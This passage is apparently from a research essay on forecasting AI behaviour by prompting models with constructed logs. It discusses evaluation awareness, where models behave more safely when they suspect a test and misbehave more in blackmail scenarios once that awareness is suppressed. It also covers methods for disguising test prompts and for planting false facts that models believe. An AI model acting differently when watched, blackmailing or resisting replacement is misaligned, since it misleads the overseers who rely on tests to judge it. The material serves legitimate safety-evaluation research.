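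Steering gives similar results. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers suppressed features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) cite a finding by the company Goodfire and AISI that newer open models more often mention being tested and look safer than they are as a result. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

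What a model writes is an unreliable guide to whether it suspects a test, though. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, steering a specially trained model towards recognising a test made it act more as it would in a test, but did not make it mention one correspondingly more often. The same study found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions for models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness. The blackmail test's critic deleted a clause telling the model to analyse its situation, and that clause may have worked in a similar way to those instructions.

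A model that treats the blackmail scenario as a thriller should produce more blackmail, and one that treats it as a safety test should produce less, even though both treat the scenario as invented. Removing signs of a test from the prompt could therefore make the output more dramatic, while removing signs of fiction could make it less so.

Suspicion that comes from the task itself does less damage to a test. Souly and colleagues point out that if models are given the same tasks in real use, the same suspicion will arise there, so the test will still be representative. This argument doesn't help much with tasks that nobody yet gives to a deployed model.

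None of these experiments measured whether suspicion changes a forecast about another system. A simple test would be to put the sentence "Researchers composed this log to query a language model" above half of a set of genuine logs and compare the probabilities in the outcome field. A predictor that uses the conditional reading should give nearly the same forecast with and without the sentence. If the forecast changes a lot, the author reading is probably affecting it.

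### Attempts to hide the prompt

Most of the proposed remedies try to make the model treat a constructed record as genuine. The simplest is to add corroborating documents, like the support ticket, invoice and staff rota suggested earlier. This adds more details to keep consistent. It also suggests that something went wrong, because the person most likely to have collected four documents about one routine replacement is an investigator.

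*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a 2022 post by Lucassen and colleagues, describes a more extreme version. To get a prediction of future alignment research, a user would write fake press statements, news articles and papers about worldwide cooperation on alignment, then end the prompt with the title of a research overview. The post warns that the less likely the described events are, the lower the probability the model will assign to their having happened naturally. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 10,000 that there is a hidden AI able to arrange any events it wants, and the described events had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening without one. The odds of a hidden AI then rise to 1 to 10. The post recommends conditioning on the broadest sufficient description, because every unnecessary detail makes the scenario less likely.

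That calculation assumes a very capable hidden AI, but the general point also holds for other explanations, including that somebody made the text up. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that asking more of a predictive model always means conditioning on something less likely. Adding corroboration therefore makes the condition only slightly less likely for a support desk's changeover, but much less likely for the unusual events that people most want to ask about.

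A developer could instead attach accurate metadata to the training data, so that the model trusts metadata in later prompts. This fails if the model has learned that the text it predicts includes prompts as well as training data, and that prompts can contain invented metadata. It also doesn't help someone who can only prompt a finished model.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested a related method. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on synthetic documents about thousands of invented facts. Each document followed a tag that stated the fact it assumed. They then put a false fact the model had never seen in the tag and asked simple questions about it. They counted a reply as a success if it used the fact without naming the prompt as its source. The success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts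 and 86% after training on 10,000.

They also translated the model's internal activity into words while it answered. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up about as rarely for the false facts in the tag as for true ones. Many training tags stated falsehoods, but each document agreed with its tag, which probably taught the model to rely on the tags. A tag that named a document's source might work the same way, but this experiment didn't test one.

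The method worked worst for invented events set after the model's training data ended, which is where documentary prompts would most need it. The model tended to attribute these facts to the prompt, and a made-up log of a recent changeover describes such an event. The fine-tuned model also gave up its false claims more easily when challenged than models trained on a single fact did. When Sutradhar and Roger used the tag to change evaluation awareness in scenarios like the blackmail test, it didn't clearly do better than the same text in the system prompt. They expect the method could be harder to apply to more capable models, which are more likely to detect a conflict with what they learned in training.

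A third option is to train a separate model, a discriminator, to tell genuine text from prompts, and to use only prompts that it classes as genuine. The discriminator has to be at least as good at this as the predictor, or the predictor will detect prompts that the discriminator missed. An author who writes 100 versions of a log and keeps the one the discriminator rates most genuine will also tend to select a version with flaws that the discriminator misses.

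Filtering could also bias the forecast. A discriminator that treated an opportunity for sabotage as a sign of a test, as the Claude models in the study by Souly and colleagues did, would reject logs that contain warning signs and pass those that don't, so the forecasts would be too low.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also suggests using a discriminator differently. A user could condition the model on the statement that a discriminator found a dog in a picture, instead of on an invented picture of a dog. In the telecoms case, the prompt would contain a reviewer's summary of the log instead of the log itself. This leaves fewer details to fake, but also gives the model less information about the case.

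An author could leave out whatever is impossible to fake, such as a valid checksum or tomorrow's news. A good predictor should then average over the possible values of the missing parts. But if a record lacks precisely the details that would be hard to invent, their absence is a clue that the record is fake. The author also can't easily be sure that nothing checkable remains, since the predictor may use checks that the author doesn't know about.

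Starting from a real record and changing one field avoids many of these problems. Suppose a company has a log of a planned replacement of its billing software. A user could cut the log off just after the replacement starts, make a copy with the software's name changed to "support-agent", and compare the forecasts from the two versions. Any clue in both versions should affect both forecasts, so the difference between them comes mainly from the changed name.

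But changing one detail can make other lines wrong. For example, a line about a queue of customers would be wrong for billing software, as would a line about issuing invoices for a support agent. If the original log was in the training data, the model might treat the new name as a typo and repeat the original outcome. The method also works only for cases close to something that really happened, and it needs access to private records. A genuine record doesn't guarantee a good forecast either, as OpenAI's errors with real conversations show.

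Because of such checks, Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anything can keep a model from recognising a prompt. They are more hopeful about getting the model to use the conditional reading even after it recognises the prompt. They are quite uncertain whether training will produce this behaviour, but think it at least plausible.

### Asking openly

A user who wants to know what a model would predict if a log were genuine can ask for that directly. The prompt might begin, "The following log is hypothetical. Suppose it is genuine. What is the probability that the old system interferes with the replacement?" Because the prompt already says the log is hypothetical, the method doesn't get worse as models get better at recognising constructed text.

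This suits chat-trained models, which learned to answer questions and already receive a pasted log as a user's message. It also requires less of the model than a disguise does. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, when the original Qwen3-8B used a false fact from the tag, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. They counted that as a failure because they wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. It would be acceptable for a conditional forecast, since the model only has to use the premise.

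Models don't always use the information in the tag. In one of their comparisons, the original model acted on false facts in the tag in only 30% of its replies. An open question would probably do better, because the tag didn't ask the model to suppose anything, and some of those facts contradicted basic knowledge, which little in a support desk's log would do.

The main argument against asking a chat-trained model is that the Assistant makes the forecast, and its preferences may affect the answer, as they did in the coin-flip experiment. If asked whether an AI will resist replacement, it could be similarly biased towards predicting good behaviour. The experiment in *Value Leakage* offers some hope, since stating openly that the prompt was a test reduced bias. But the result concerns bias in the model's own answers, and a less biased model can still make poor forecasts.

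The apparent purpose of the question may matter too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes between reasoning that treats a prompt as a test of the model's abilities and reasoning that treats it as a test of the model's limits. Qwen3-32B complied with the request 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took the prompt for a test of ability. A user who asks openly should probably present the task as a forecasting exercise and avoid suggesting that it examines the model's attitude to being shut down.

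Base models are harder to ask, because the user has to write a document in which an answer would naturally follow a hypothetical case, such as a forecasting exercise that includes a log. People who write exercises usually plant a problem in them, so the document should explain that its cases came from a random sample of replacements, most of them presumably uneventful. It should end with the same outcome field as before.

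A user can also combine an open question with a documentary frame. They could give a chat-trained model the full log, state that it is hypothetical and ask for a single value, then give the base model the same log without any explanation. If the open question gives 0.2% and the bare log gives 5%, the gap could come from the models' training as well as from the prompts, so the user should also try each prompt on each model before attributing the gap to the disguise.
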